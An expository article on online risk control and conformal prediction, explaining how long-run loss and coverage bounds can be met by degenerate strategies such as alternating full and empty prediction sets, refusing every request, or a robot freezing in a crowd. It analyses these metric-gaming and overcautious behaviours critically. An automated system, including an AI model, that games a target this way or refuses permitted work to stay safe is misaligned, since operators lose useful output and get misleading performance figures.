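# How a Learner Can Meet a Long-Run Loss Target Without Being Safe or Useful

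## What a long-run loss bound promises

Online risk control is a family of statistical methods for systems that make a series of decisions and learn after each one how badly it went. The methods adjust a single setting as results come in, so that the average loss over many decisions ends up at or below a level the operator chose beforehand. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the best-known method, adaptive conformal inference, for forecasts given as ranges. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to decisions in general, such as how near a robot may drive to people.

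These methods are attractive because they assume so little. Most statistical guarantees need future data to resemble past data in some way, but these hold for every possible sequence of data, including one that an adversary picks to do harm. However, they cover only the average loss, and a system can have an acceptable average loss while ignoring its data or refusing every difficult job. Explaining how requires the exact statement of the guarantee and its short proof.

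### Rounds, losses and a control variable

In each round t, the system receives an input xₜ, makes a decision, and then observes the outcome yₜ. A loss function turns the decision and the outcome into a number ℓₜ between 0 and 1, where 0 means nothing went wrong in that round.

Take an imaginary delivery robot that gets 10,000 requests. The input is a request plus whatever the sensors show about the route. The robot can drive fast, drive slowly or refuse. The loss is 1 if there is an incident with a pedestrian and 0 if there is none. Four out of five requests lead down quiet streets, and the fifth leads through a crowded square. The incident rates are invented, but the arithmetic is easy to follow:

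| | Share of requests | Incident rate when fast | Incident rate when slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 80% | 1% | 0% |
| Crowded square | 20% | 30% | 10% |

A fast delivery has a useful output of 1, a slow one 0.6, and a refusal 0. The operator sets a target of 5%, or 500 incidents over the 10,000 requests. Driving fast everywhere causes 80 incidents on the quiet streets and 600 in the square, a rate of 6.8%, which exceeds the target. Driving fast on the quiet streets and slowly in the square causes 80 and 200 incidents, a rate of 2.8%, with an average output of 0.92.

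Anyone with the table can choose a sensible policy, but the operator of a real robot has no such table, and the rates may change over time. So the methods put all the choices on one scale, the control variable λ, and adjust λ by trial and error. A larger λ always means more aggressive behaviour. For the robot, λ = 0 could mean refusing everything and λ = 1 driving fast everywhere, with more careful mixtures in between. λ can also act less directly. In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) add λ as slack to the constraint that keeps a robot clear of pedestrians, so a larger value loosens the constraint.

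The 2023 paper by Lekeufack and colleagues is inconsistent about the direction of λ. It introduces λ as ordering decisions "from least to most conservative", associates large λ with aggressive decisions a few lines later, and reverses the direction again for the robot experiment. The theorem holds only if larger λ means more aggressive decisions, which is also the convention Huriot and Sibai use.

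### The conformal controller

The rule that moves λ is the conformal controller. Write ε for the target and η for a positive step size. After each round,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

A loss above the target lowers λ, and a loss below the target raises it. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, an incident lowers the robot's λ by 0.0475, and a clean request raises it by 0.0025. It takes 19 clean requests to offset one incident, so λ stays level only when one request in twenty causes an incident.

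The bound comes from adding up the updates. After t rounds,

λₜ₊₁ = λ₁ + η[(ε − ℓ₁) + (ε − ℓ₂) + … + (ε − ℓₜ)],

and moving the losses to one side gives

average loss over t rounds = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

This identity holds for any losses, without statistical assumptions, because λ is a running total of how far past losses have deviated from the target. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) calls such a total an integrator, a term from control engineering. The average loss can end up well above ε only if λ has fallen a long way, so it remains to show that λ has a lower bound.

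The theorem's guarantee depends on an assumption that Lekeufack and colleagues call *eventually safe*. There must be a level λsafe and a number of rounds K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λsafe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε, whatever inputs and outcomes arrive. The paper states this condition for the first K rounds, but the proof applies it to any K rounds in a row. The condition allows K rounds because caution can take time to work. Even the most careful planner may be unable to change a robot's path within one time step, though it might within several.

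The condition must hold "whatever inputs and outcomes arrive", which is a strong demand. Driving slowly does not meet it for the delivery robot, because a long run of requests through the square would bring a 10% incident rate, double the target. Refusing does meet the condition, so this robot's λsafe is the level at which it refuses everything, and K is 1. Many systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no such option, and Lekeufack and colleagues say that whether one exists depends on knowledge of the domain.

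Given the assumption, λ never falls below λsafe − Kη. Suppose it did, and let t be the first round below this floor. Each update lowers λ by at most η, so λ was below λsafe − (K − 1)η one round earlier and, continuing back, below λsafe in round t − K. (There are K earlier rounds as long as λ starts no lower than λsafe − η, which the theorem requires. With a lower start, the excess still shrinks like 1/t.) So λ was in the safe region throughout the K rounds before t, and the average loss over those rounds was at most ε. K updates with an average loss of at most ε cannot lower λ on balance, so λ in round t is at least as high as it was in round t − K. But λ was at or above the floor in round t − K, because t was the first round below it, so λ is also at or above the floor in round t, which is a contradiction.

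Putting the floor into the identity gives the theorem. For every t from K onwards,

average loss over t rounds ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λsafe)/η + K)/t.

If the robot starts at λ₁ = 1, driving fast everywhere, with λsafe = 0, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the numerator is 1/0.05 + 1 = 21. After 1,000 requests, the incident rate exceeds the 5% target by at most 0.021, so it is at most 7.1%.

Total losses never exceed 21 plus ε times the number of rounds, and the allowance of 21 does not grow with time. Over 100 requests, the allowance adds 21 percentage points to the permitted loss rate, which makes the bound nearly useless. Over 10,000 requests, the bound caps incidents at 521, a rate of 5.21%. A larger step shrinks the allowance, to 3 at η = 0.5, but a single incident then moves λ almost halfway across its range, and the robot swings between speeding and refusing. The bound does not account for these swings.

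The proof uses the size limit on the losses, the update rule and the safe level. Because it assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, they need not be independent, and the theorem holds even when the robot's driving affects the requests it gets next.

### Misses by a prediction set

Adaptive conformal inference is the same controller with a particular loss. The system outputs a *prediction set*, a set of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one, instead of a single forecast. The loss is 1 if the true outcome falls outside the set (a miss) and 0 if it falls inside. *Coverage* is the fraction of rounds without a miss. The set of all possible outcomes never misses, and the empty set always does.

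Building a set requires a *score* that measures how badly a candidate outcome fits the model's forecast, for instance the distance between the two. The set contains every outcome whose score is at or below a threshold. Standard conformal prediction takes the threshold from past scores. For 90% coverage, it is roughly the value that 90% of them did not exceed. This works if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it can fail on market data. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of stocks with a 90% target, and the standard method fell short of that target for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

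Their remedy leaves the scores alone and moves the level at which the threshold is read off. Write α for the permitted miss rate, αₜ for the working level in round t, and errₜ for the miss indicator. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

and the set in round t uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores. This is the conformal controller with λₜ = αₜ, step size γ, target α and the miss as the loss. A larger αₜ gives a smaller, more aggressive set. In the Fannie Mae case coverage stayed near 90% through the crisis. The paper plots four of the twelve stocks that its authors examined, chosen because the fixed recipe clearly failed on them, though the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

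The safe level costs nothing here. Once αₜ reaches 0 the threshold becomes infinite by convention, the system puts out the full set, and a miss is impossible. At the other end, once αₜ goes above 1 the set is empty and a miss is certain. So αₜ is trapped between −γ and 1 + γ, and the summing argument now gives limits on both sides:

|average miss rate over T rounds − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

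With the values from the stock experiment, α₁ = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the numerator is 181 misses. Bounding the two sides separately gives at most 21 misses too many and at most 181 too few. The miss rate must therefore converge to 10% and cannot settle at a lower value such as 3%. A general conformal controller has no such lower limit on its long-run loss, because even its most aggressive setting may have a loss below the target. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) gets a two-sided result for any bounded loss by requiring the full set to have a loss below the target and the empty set to have a loss above it.

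The guarantee depends on αₜ keeping a complete tally of hits and misses, and clipping αₜ to the range from 0 to 1 discards part of that tally. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method for safety analysis with learned simulators of an environment, states the guarantee for the update "without clipping". A programmer might well clip αₜ, since a negative miss rate looks like a bug. Suppose an adversary sends an extreme outcome whenever the set is finite. At αₜ = 0 the set is full, so there is no miss and αₜ rises to 0.0005. Now the set is finite and the adversary causes a miss, which should take αₜ to −0.004. Clipping resets it to 0 and the cycle repeats, so there is a miss every second round when the target is one in ten. Without clipping, αₜ needs nine covered rounds to return to 0.0005, and the miss rate is exactly 10%.

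Many later papers update the threshold directly, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit, so a larger threshold means more caution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, point out that each update is a gradient step on the *pinball loss*, which adds 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and α for each unit by which it falls short. Although this makes the method look like an ordinary learning algorithm, the coverage bound does not follow from the theory of such algorithms. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, trace the bound to the threshold staying bounded, as argued above.

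The bound is the same whether the model's forecasts are good or terrible. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method builds its prediction sets, but the guarantee stays the same because the update depends only on the sequence of hits and misses.

### What does not follow from the bound

A long-run loss bound guarantees nothing about any single round. With a constant step, the sets do not settle down to 90% coverage in each round, even when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the model never changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the coverage of the current set is 0 infinitely often and 1 infinitely often (their proof takes α to be rational). Roughly, chance eventually produces a run of hits or misses long enough to push the threshold off one end of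 the scale.

This is partly a consequence of so tight a bound. An ideal forecaster, whose sets each had exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, would still have lucky and unlucky stretches. Its number of misses would have a standard deviation of 30 after 10,000 rounds and 300 after a million. The stock-market settings allow an excess of only 21 misses, however many rounds there are. The ideal forecaster would therefore break the bound routinely, and a method that keeps it has to depart from ideal behaviour to hold its total misses near the target. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) make this precise in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. If the gap between the miss rate and its target must shrink like 1/T, as it does with a constant step, the hits and misses must differ from the ideal forecaster's on a constant share of rounds in the worst case, even if the method knows the distribution.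 If the gap may shrink like 1/√T or more slowly, the requirement does not increase the order of the error that already comes from having to learn the distribution. Steps that shrink over time make use of this slack. On stable data, the coverage of each set then approaches 90%, but the long-run bound is looser.

The bound also covers all the rounds together, so it sets no limit for any particular type of input. The robot that drives slowly in the square has an incident rate of 2.8% overall and 10% in the square, where 200 of its 280 incidents happen. Because it is 220 incidents under the target, the controller raises λ. If a higher λ means driving fast through the square more often, the robot can do so on 55% of its trips there and have exactly 500 incidents. The overall rate is then 5%, as the operator asked, and the rate in the square is 21%. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't limit errors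 for each type of input either because, as Ramalingam and colleagues note, it chooses its level without using the current input. Coverage within each group of inputs is a separate requirement that needs a different algorithm.

A long-run loss bound does not guarantee usefulness either. The losses in the proof are incidents or misses, so a robot with an output of 0.92 and a robot with an output of 0 can satisfy the same inequality. Lekeufack and colleagues tried their controller in simulations of a robot among pedestrians, an assembly line and a trading agent. They write that "no guarantees on utility are provided" for a version that maximises predicted utility. A test by Feldman and colleagues shows that a model can meet its target without being very useful. The model estimated the distance to every point in images of a road, with an interval around each estimate and a target of 80% coverage.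 Coverage was 80.00%, but the intervals were 18.04 metres long on average, and the theorem applies only to coverage.

Finally, the average covers only the rounds that happened. Take the robot that drives fast on quiet streets and slowly in the square, and suppose that half of its requests lead through the square instead of a fifth. It drives the same way in each place as before, but its incident rate rises from 2.8% to 5.5%. A controller would respond by lowering λ, and the bound would still hold on the new sequence. But a rate of 2.8% on last month's requests doesn't bound the rate that the same driving will produce next month, and the rate can fall because the robot drives better or because fewer requests lead through the square.

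## Hitting the target without looking at the data

A system can meet a coverage target without learning anything about what it predicts. For 90% coverage, it can output the set of all possible values on nine rounds in ten and the empty set on the tenth. The full set always contains the true value and the empty set never does, so long-run coverage is 90% whatever the data. This is the simplest case of degenerate behaviour, which meets the loss bound but defeats the operator's purpose in setting it. An analyst who wanted a range for tomorrow's stock volatility would get either every possible value or none.

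### The schedule and its proof

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, wrote the schedule down for intervals around a point forecast. The radius is half the interval's width, and they assume that the outcome never lies farther than D from the forecast. In a run of T rounds, the system uses radius D for the first ⌊(1 − α)T⌋ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down, and radius 0 for the rest. It cannot miss with radius D. If it always misses with radius 0, the miss rate is

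(T − ⌊(1 − α)T⌋)/T,

which is never below α and exceeds it by less than 1/T.

With α = 0.1 and T = 1,000, there are 900 full sets and 100 empty ones, so the miss rate is exactly 10%. With T = 1,005, there are 904 full sets and 101 empty ones, so the rate is about 10.05%. The calculation does not use the outcomes, so it holds for stock prices, coin tosses and data that an adversary picks after reading the schedule.

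The result is exact only if the last sets are truly empty. An interval of radius 0 still contains the forecast itself, so it scores a hit whenever the forecast is exactly right. This could happen often if the outcome is a daily count that is usually zero. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) gets empty sets by allowing negative radii.

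Judged by the bound, the schedule does better than adaptive conformal inference. The schedule ends less than one miss away from its target, while the bound for adaptive conformal inference, with the stock-market settings, allows an excess of 21 misses.

This strategy needs to know T in advance, and it puts all its misses in one block at the end. Bhatnagar and colleagues remark that alternating the two kinds of set makes the bound hold at every round. One way is to output the empty set in each round where ⌊αt⌋ goes up, which for α = 0.1 means rounds 10, 20, 30 and so on. After t rounds there have been ⌊αt⌋ misses, so the count never exceeds αt and is always less than one miss below it. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that even an ideal forecaster cannot guarantee this, because chance can push its count above αt.

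A randomised version drops the fixed pattern. In each round the system outputs the empty set with probability 0.1 and the full set otherwise, so it has a 90% chance of a hit whatever the outcome. Over 1,000 rounds it misses 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, an ideal forecaster also misses independently with probability 0.1 in each round. The two records of hits and misses therefore have the same distribution, and nobody could tell the two systems apart by studying the length of runs or the spacing of misses. They would have to examine the sets themselves.

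Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, describes a similar predictor that ignores the data and outputs a random subset of the possible outcomes. She also notes that no method can output much smaller sets if it must guarantee 90% coverage in one round on arbitrary data. A method that covers every point of a range with probability at least 0.9 must, on average, include at least 90% of the range.

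The delivery robot can meet its target in the same way. Suppose that it can also drive blind, with its sensors off, and that this always causes an incident and never delivers the parcel. The robot refuses 95% of requests and drives blind on the other 5%. Over 10,000 requests it causes 500 incidents, exactly the 5% target, and its useful output is zero. This policy satisfies the bound, as does the sensible one, with its 280 incidents and output of 0.92. The blind drives only raise the average loss to the target. The robot could leave them out because its bound limits losses only from above, whereas a method with a two-sided coverage bound needs its empty sets.

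### Why a guarantee for every sequence permits this

Because the bound holds for every sequence, it holds for a sequence of fair coin tosses, where there is nothing to learn. The bound therefore cannot depend on the system having learned anything.

Any method with such a guarantee also has to make some moves whose result is certain. Suppose a method guarantees that its misses never exceed αt by more than a fixed allowance. Once it has used up the allowance, another miss would break the guarantee. The next outcome could be anything, so the method has to output the full set. If it also guarantees that its misses never fall too far below αt, it sometimes has to output the empty set for the same reason.

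Gui and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule that can be added to any other method. The rule substitutes the full set when a miss would push the number of misses above an upper limit, and the empty set when a hit would leave it below a lower limit. Otherwise it keeps the method's own set. The tightest limits they consider keep the number of misses within half a miss of αt. With α = 0.1, the rule then keeps the method's own set only in rounds 5, 15, 25 and so on, and uses full or empty sets in the other nine of every ten rounds. Any method that stays within these limits on every sequence must do the same.

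If the allowance grows faster than √t, the rule changes, on average, only a bounded number of an ideal forecaster's hits and misses, however long the run. A method with a long-run guarantee must therefore be able to output the trivial sets, but it may rarely have to.

An ordinary conformal controller can also turn into the schedule if its step is very large. The radius then jumps from zero to far above every score, drifts back down and jumps again. For example, let the largest possible score be 1, α = 0.1 and the step 10, and start with a radius of 0. A miss raises the radius by 10 × 0.9 = 9. The next nine rounds are certain hits that each lower the radius by 1, so it returns to 0 and the system misses again (unless the forecast is exact). Liu and colleagues prove that this controller's number of misses differs from its target by at most 1/η + 1, where η is the step. That is 1.1 misses with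 a step of 10 and 21 with a step of 0.05. The useless setting therefore has the much tighter guarantee, and Liu and colleagues warn that this could tempt someone to choose a very large step.

Full sets also occur in tests on real data. Liu and colleagues ran several methods on American Express share prices from 2008 to 2018 with a 95% target, including DtACI, a successor to adaptive conformal inference that runs several step sizes at once and weights them by recent performance. DtACI covered 95.6% of outcomes, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinitely wide. These raised the coverage figure only slightly, since the finite intervals covered between about 94% and 95% of outcomes, judging from the paper's figures. But on the days with infinite intervals, the method gave no information about the price.

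### How recent papers put the problem

If a system promises 90% coverage and delivers 60%, the coverage figure reveals a real fault, so Liu and colleagues go a little too far when they call coverage on its own "a meaningless metric". But the figure is uninformative when it matches the target, because an ignorant system can match it too, as their own trivial predictor shows.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, write that controlling long-run coverage "does not, by itself, preclude vacuous solutions". They prove that, for any α up to one half, some algorithm outputs only the empty set and the whole number line and still has a long-run coverage of exactly 1 − α. They attribute this to averaging the coverage before comparing it with the target. With α = 0.1, for example, an algorithm can output the whole line on nine rounds in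 ten, where its coverage of 100% is 10 points too high, and the empty set on the tenth, where its coverage of 0% is 90 points too low. The average coverage is exactly right, but the average distance from the target is 18 points. Measuring the distance in each round reveals the problem, but it requires a probability of coverage for each round. They therefore assume that the data are independent, but allow the distribution to drift.

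According to Srinivas, earlier work on online methods treated coverage as a stand-in for efficiency, expecting it to keep the sets informative. A method that may not cover much more than 90% must leave some outcomes out of its sets. The schedule does this by leaving out every outcome on one round in ten and none on the others. Bhatnagar and colleagues use it to argue for also measuring regret, since the schedule's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds even on very simple data.

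### Forecasters who know nothing

Economists and statisticians faced a similar problem earlier with probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she said 30%, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Dawid proposed calibration as a test of forecasters in 1982 and showed that a true expert passes it. In 1998, Foster and Vohra showed that a charlatan with no knowledge of the weather can always pass it too, as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) recounts.

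The charlatan has a harder job than the full-and-empty schedule, because no forecast of rain is certain to come true. If his forecasts were predictable, an adversary could make it rain exactly on the days when he put the chance of rain below 50%. So he picks his forecasts partly at random, and the adversary may know his method but not the result of the random draw.

Foster published a short recipe of this kind in 1999. The charlatan keeps a running error for each value he uses, which is the number of rainy days minus the number his forecasts implied. A forecast of 0% can never be too high, and a forecast of 100% can never be too low. So unless some value has no error at all, there are two neighbouring values of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Suppose that these are 50%, with 6 more rainy days than forecast, and 60%, with 3 fewer. He picks 50% with probability 1/3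 and 60% with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to the errors. Multiply each possible change in a running error by the error itself, and average over the draw:

- if it rains, 1/3 × 6 × 0.5 + 2/3 × (−3) × 0.4 = 0.2;
- if it stays dry, 1/3 × 6 × (−0.5) + 2/3 × (−3) × (−0.6) = 0.2.

This number no longer depends on the weather. Each day, the sum of the squared errors grows on average by twice this number, plus at most 1. The number shrinks as the values move closer together, so a fine enough grid keeps every running error small compared with the number of days.

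The problem extends beyond calibration. In 2003, Sandroni proved that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test on a finite amount of data, whatever process generates the data, then an ignorant expert can also make forecasts that are likely to pass, whatever happens. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew which lottery nature was using to choose the data would probably pass. The minimax theorem then implies that one randomised strategy does well against every lottery, and so against every sequence. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), Shmaya extended the result in 2008 to all tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made along the way.

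Some tests do defeat the charlatan, but they ask for more than a record of forecasts and outcomes:

- Olszewski and Sandroni, in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), have the expert announce a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts he would make after events that never happen.
- *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* needs only the actual forecasts, but the tester must know that the order of the data carries no information, and she needs unlimited data.
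- Feinberg and Stewart test several experts together, as *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes. On the days when one expert says 30% and another says 60%, at most one of them can be calibrated.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass mark with the question of whether a forecaster would accept a contract whose payment depends on the outcome.

The results on calibration and coverage have the same root. If a test must accept a competent forecaster on every possible process, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too, so passing is no evidence of knowledge. The results differ in what the user gets. Suppose it rains every second day, and one forecaster says 100% and 0% on the right days while another says 50% every day. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) observes of such a pair that both are calibrated, although the first is much more useful. Still, the second forecaster's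 50% accurately states how often it rains, and a user could bet on it without being cheated. By contrast, the sets in the full-and-empty schedule are labeled 90%, but none of them has a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

Calibration rules this out because it checks each forecast value separately, while long-run coverage pools all the sets. Some online methods meet a stricter requirement, which is to reach the target coverage separately for each size of set. The schedule would fail this requirement because its full sets have 100% coverage and its empty sets have 0%.

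## Always taking the cautious option

If a safety target only sets a maximum loss, a system can meet it by never taking a risk. A delivery robot that refuses every request causes no incidents but delivers nothing. Similarly, a forecaster who may miss at most one outcome in ten can list every possible outcome each day, and a chatbot with a limit on harmful answers can refuse every question.

### Why the controller moves away from caution

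The conformal controller does not stay this cautious on its own, because every clean request raises the robot's λ by ηε (0.0025 when η and ε are both 0.05). A robot that starts at λ = 0, where it refuses everything, would need 400 clean requests to reach λ = 1, where it drives fast everywhere. After t rounds without a loss, λ is λ₁ + ηεt, which grows without limit. So a system under this controller can avoid losses forever only if its most aggressive behaviour causes no loss on the data that arrive. The robot starts having incidents as λ rises, and λ then hovers around the level that gives the target rate.

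The size of this upward push is ηε, so a small step weakens it. With η = 0.0001, a robot that starts at λ = 0 reaches only λ = 0.05 after 10,000 clean requests, and it refuses nearly all of them. The loss bound doesn't reflect this delay, because it is ε + K/t for every step size when λ starts at the safe level.

A strict target has the same effect. If the operator allows one incident in 10,000 requests and keeps η at 0.05, λ needs 200,000 clean requests to rise from 0 to 1, and 9,999 to offset one incident. With a target of zero, λ can never rise, because no loss is below zero.

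Caution also persists when the cautious action causes losses. Suppose the robot waits on the pavement whenever it refuses a request, and people sometimes walk into it there. If these collisions happen on 4% of requests, λ rises by only 0.0005 per request on average, because waiting already uses up most of the permitted incidents. If they happen on 6% of requests, the incident rate exceeds the target even at full caution. λ then keeps falling on average, so the robot never leaves its most cautious setting and delivers nothing. The theorem does not apply because the system is no longer eventually safe.

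Finally, a designer can set λ low and leave it there. Without the update, nothing raises λ, and a designer whose superiors look only at the incident count has little reason to add something that does.

### From a full set to standing still

A system that acts on prediction sets can become cautious because the sets are too large. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out how to act when the only information is a set S that contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. The worst expected loss of an action is then

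worst loss inside S + α × (worst loss outside S − worst loss inside S),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The best action is the one for which this number is smallest.

Suppose the loss also counts undelivered parcels. Refusing has a loss of 1. On a clear road, a slow delivery has a loss of 0.4 and a fast one has a loss of 0. If somebody steps into the road, the loss is 20 at high speed and 4 at low speed. When S contains only the outcome "the road stays clear" and α is 0.05, the worst expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 for driving fast, 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.58 for driving slowly, and 1 for refusing, so the robot drives slowly. When S contains every outcome, the worst expected losses are 20, 4 and 1, so the robot refuses. In that case, the rule always picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss, which for most machines means doing nothing.

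### A robot crossing a crowd

Lekeufack and colleagues compared cautious and adaptive planners in a simulation where a robot crossed a busy area to a fixed goal. The people in it came from a video in the Stanford Drone Dataset, which records pedestrians on a campus from above. At every time step, the robot forecast where people would go and planned the smooth path that minimized the distance to the goal minus λ times the distance to the nearest forecast person. A larger λ means more caution here, so "avoidance weight" is a clearer name for it.

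The loss is the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target is a distance of 2 metres. The conformal controller raises the avoidance weight when somebody is closer than 2 metres and lowers it when everybody is farther away. The paper compares this controller with an aggressive planner, which fixes the weight at 0, and a conservative planner, which fixes it at a high value. A third alternative uses adaptive conformal inference with a 1% miss target to build sets around the forecast positions, then plans a path around those sets.

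| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | – | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| Adaptive conformal sets | 0 | 27.2 s | yes | 0.08 m | 5.20 m |
| Adaptive conformal sets | 0.01 | 26.7 s | yes | 0.80 m | 4.58 m |
| Adaptive conformal sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | yes | 0.79 m | 4.77 m |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
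| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | no | 1.14 m | 3.79 m |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 s | no | 1.12 m | 3.99 m |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 1.27 m | 3.60 m |
| Conservative | – | never | no | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

The conservative planner stayed far from the crowd and never reached its destination. Like the delivery robot that refuses to make deliveries, it had no collisions.

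The planner with conformal sets was slow and still collided. Lekeufack and colleagues give two reasons for the collisions. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that no path was left, so the robot stood still and people walked into it. If the working level αₜ is at its target of 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, one miss lowers αₜ to −0.089. The sets are then infinite, and the robot stands still for the 89 time steps that αₜ needs to get back to 0. The robot can stop even when the miss is irrelevant to its path, as in one example where the forecasts were wrong for a pedestrian who was far away.

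The conformal controller reacts only to the distance between the robot and the nearest person, so a bad forecast about somebody on the far side of the square has no direct effect on it. It reached the goal about 30% sooner than the planner with conformal sets, and had no collisions at the three larger step sizes. At the smallest, the weight on avoiding people rose too slowly when they came near. A small step size preserves the system's initial behaviour, which is why a delivery robot that starts at λ = 0 remains too cautious. This robot remained reckless because its initial weight was almost zero.

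However, the average distance in the last column is above the 2-metre target for every planner, including the five that collided. All nine runs would therefore have met a guarantee that the average distance will be at least 2 metres. The aggressive planner, which ignored people and came within 16 centimetres of one, has a higher average distance than any run of the conformal controller. The controller stayed safe because it reacted quickly whenever somebody came near. In its three safe runs, the nearest person was more than 2 metres away on over three quarters of the time steps, and on each of those steps the rule lowers the avoidance weight.

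The evidence is limited to one video with one start and one goal. The people in it replay recorded movements, so they can't step aside for the robot as real pedestrians might.

### An assembly line and a trading agent

In two other simulations by Lekeufack and colleagues, a system could again get zero loss by doing nothing. The first simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt, where λ is the belt's speed, from 0 to 1. The robot attempts 10√λ grasps per round on average and fails on a fraction 0.2λ of them. The target is a failure rate of 5%. When the belt is stopped, the robot has no failures but picks nothing. At full speed, it makes 8 successful grasps per round but fails on 20% of its attempts. The failure rate reaches 5% at a speed of 0.25, which gives 4.75 successful grasps per round.

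Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each, the controller did as well as an oracle given the right speed. Two trial-and-error algorithms, one designed to maximise successful grasps and the other to minimise failures, exceeded the target. This setting favours the controller's upward push, because speeding up the belt increases output all the way from standstill to the target.

In the second simulation, a trading agent each hour buys a stock, bets that its price will fall, or stays out of the market. The loss is the money lost in that hour, with a limit of 25% a year, so an agent that never trades has no losses. Over the five simulated years, the controller used up its whole loss limit whether its forecasts had a correlation of 0.1 or −0.05 with the actual returns. With the better forecasts it earned good returns, second only to a strategy that traded every hour and broke the limit. With the worse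 forecasts the average trade loses money, so it would have been better to stay out. The update rule uses only losses, so it pushes towards more risk whether or not the risk brings a benefit.

A second trader used adaptive conformal inference with 90% coverage and traded only when its interval for the return excluded zero. The paper's formulas imply that this happens in about 3% of hours with the better forecasts. The trader's losses stayed far below the limit, but it missed most of the available gains. It stayed cautious because the method controlled how often the interval missed the actual return, while the operator's limit was on money lost. The robot with conformal sets had the same problem, since its sets grew when forecasts were bad rather than when people came near.

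### The freezing robot

Roboticists knew that robots could be too cautious in crowds long before conformal methods reached the field. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem. Once the environment is complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that a workable path typically exists in these cases.

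One cause is that uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose a row of people stand 4 metres apart across the robot's way, and the planner keeps a zone free around each of them. If the radius of each zone grows by half a metre for every second of forecast, the zones touch after four seconds. The planner then treats any path that passes the row later than that as blocked, although a person could walk through the gaps. Adaptive conformal sets that widen after a miss can close the gaps in the same way.

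Trautman and Krause concluded that freezing has little to do with the forecasts for individual people or the uncertainty about them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise argues that even a robot that knew everybody's exact path would still freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. People make room for each other. Two friends walking side by side towards the robot leave no gap, but they would move apart if it kept coming. A planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot account for this. A tighter prediction set does not solve the problem, because it still predicts people's paths without accounting for how they would respond to the robot.

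Caution can also make a robot perform worse without bringing it to a halt. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the usual definition of freezing covers only the extreme case, and gives the example of a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection. It cites one study in which performance became three times worse as density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until density reached 0.55. A collision count would miss most of this loss. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge.

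### Doing nothing under a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on the average cost, such as the number of incidents. The limit only sets a maximum, so a policy of doing nothing satisfies it. Unlike the conformal controller, constrained reinforcement learning also counts reward, so the delivery robot has a better permitted policy than doing nothing. But training can still get stuck on the policy of doing nothing.

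A common method trains the system to maximise reward minus μ times cost. The penalty μ rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. Suppose the robot cannot yet tell quiet streets from the square, so it treats all requests alike. Driving fast has an output of 1 and an incident rate of 6.8%, and driving slowly has an output of 0.6 and a rate of 2%. Slow driving scores 0.6 − 0.02μ, which is negative once μ exceeds 30, and fast driving scores even lower. Refusing every request scores 0, so it becomes the best choice, although slow driving would have met the 5% limit.

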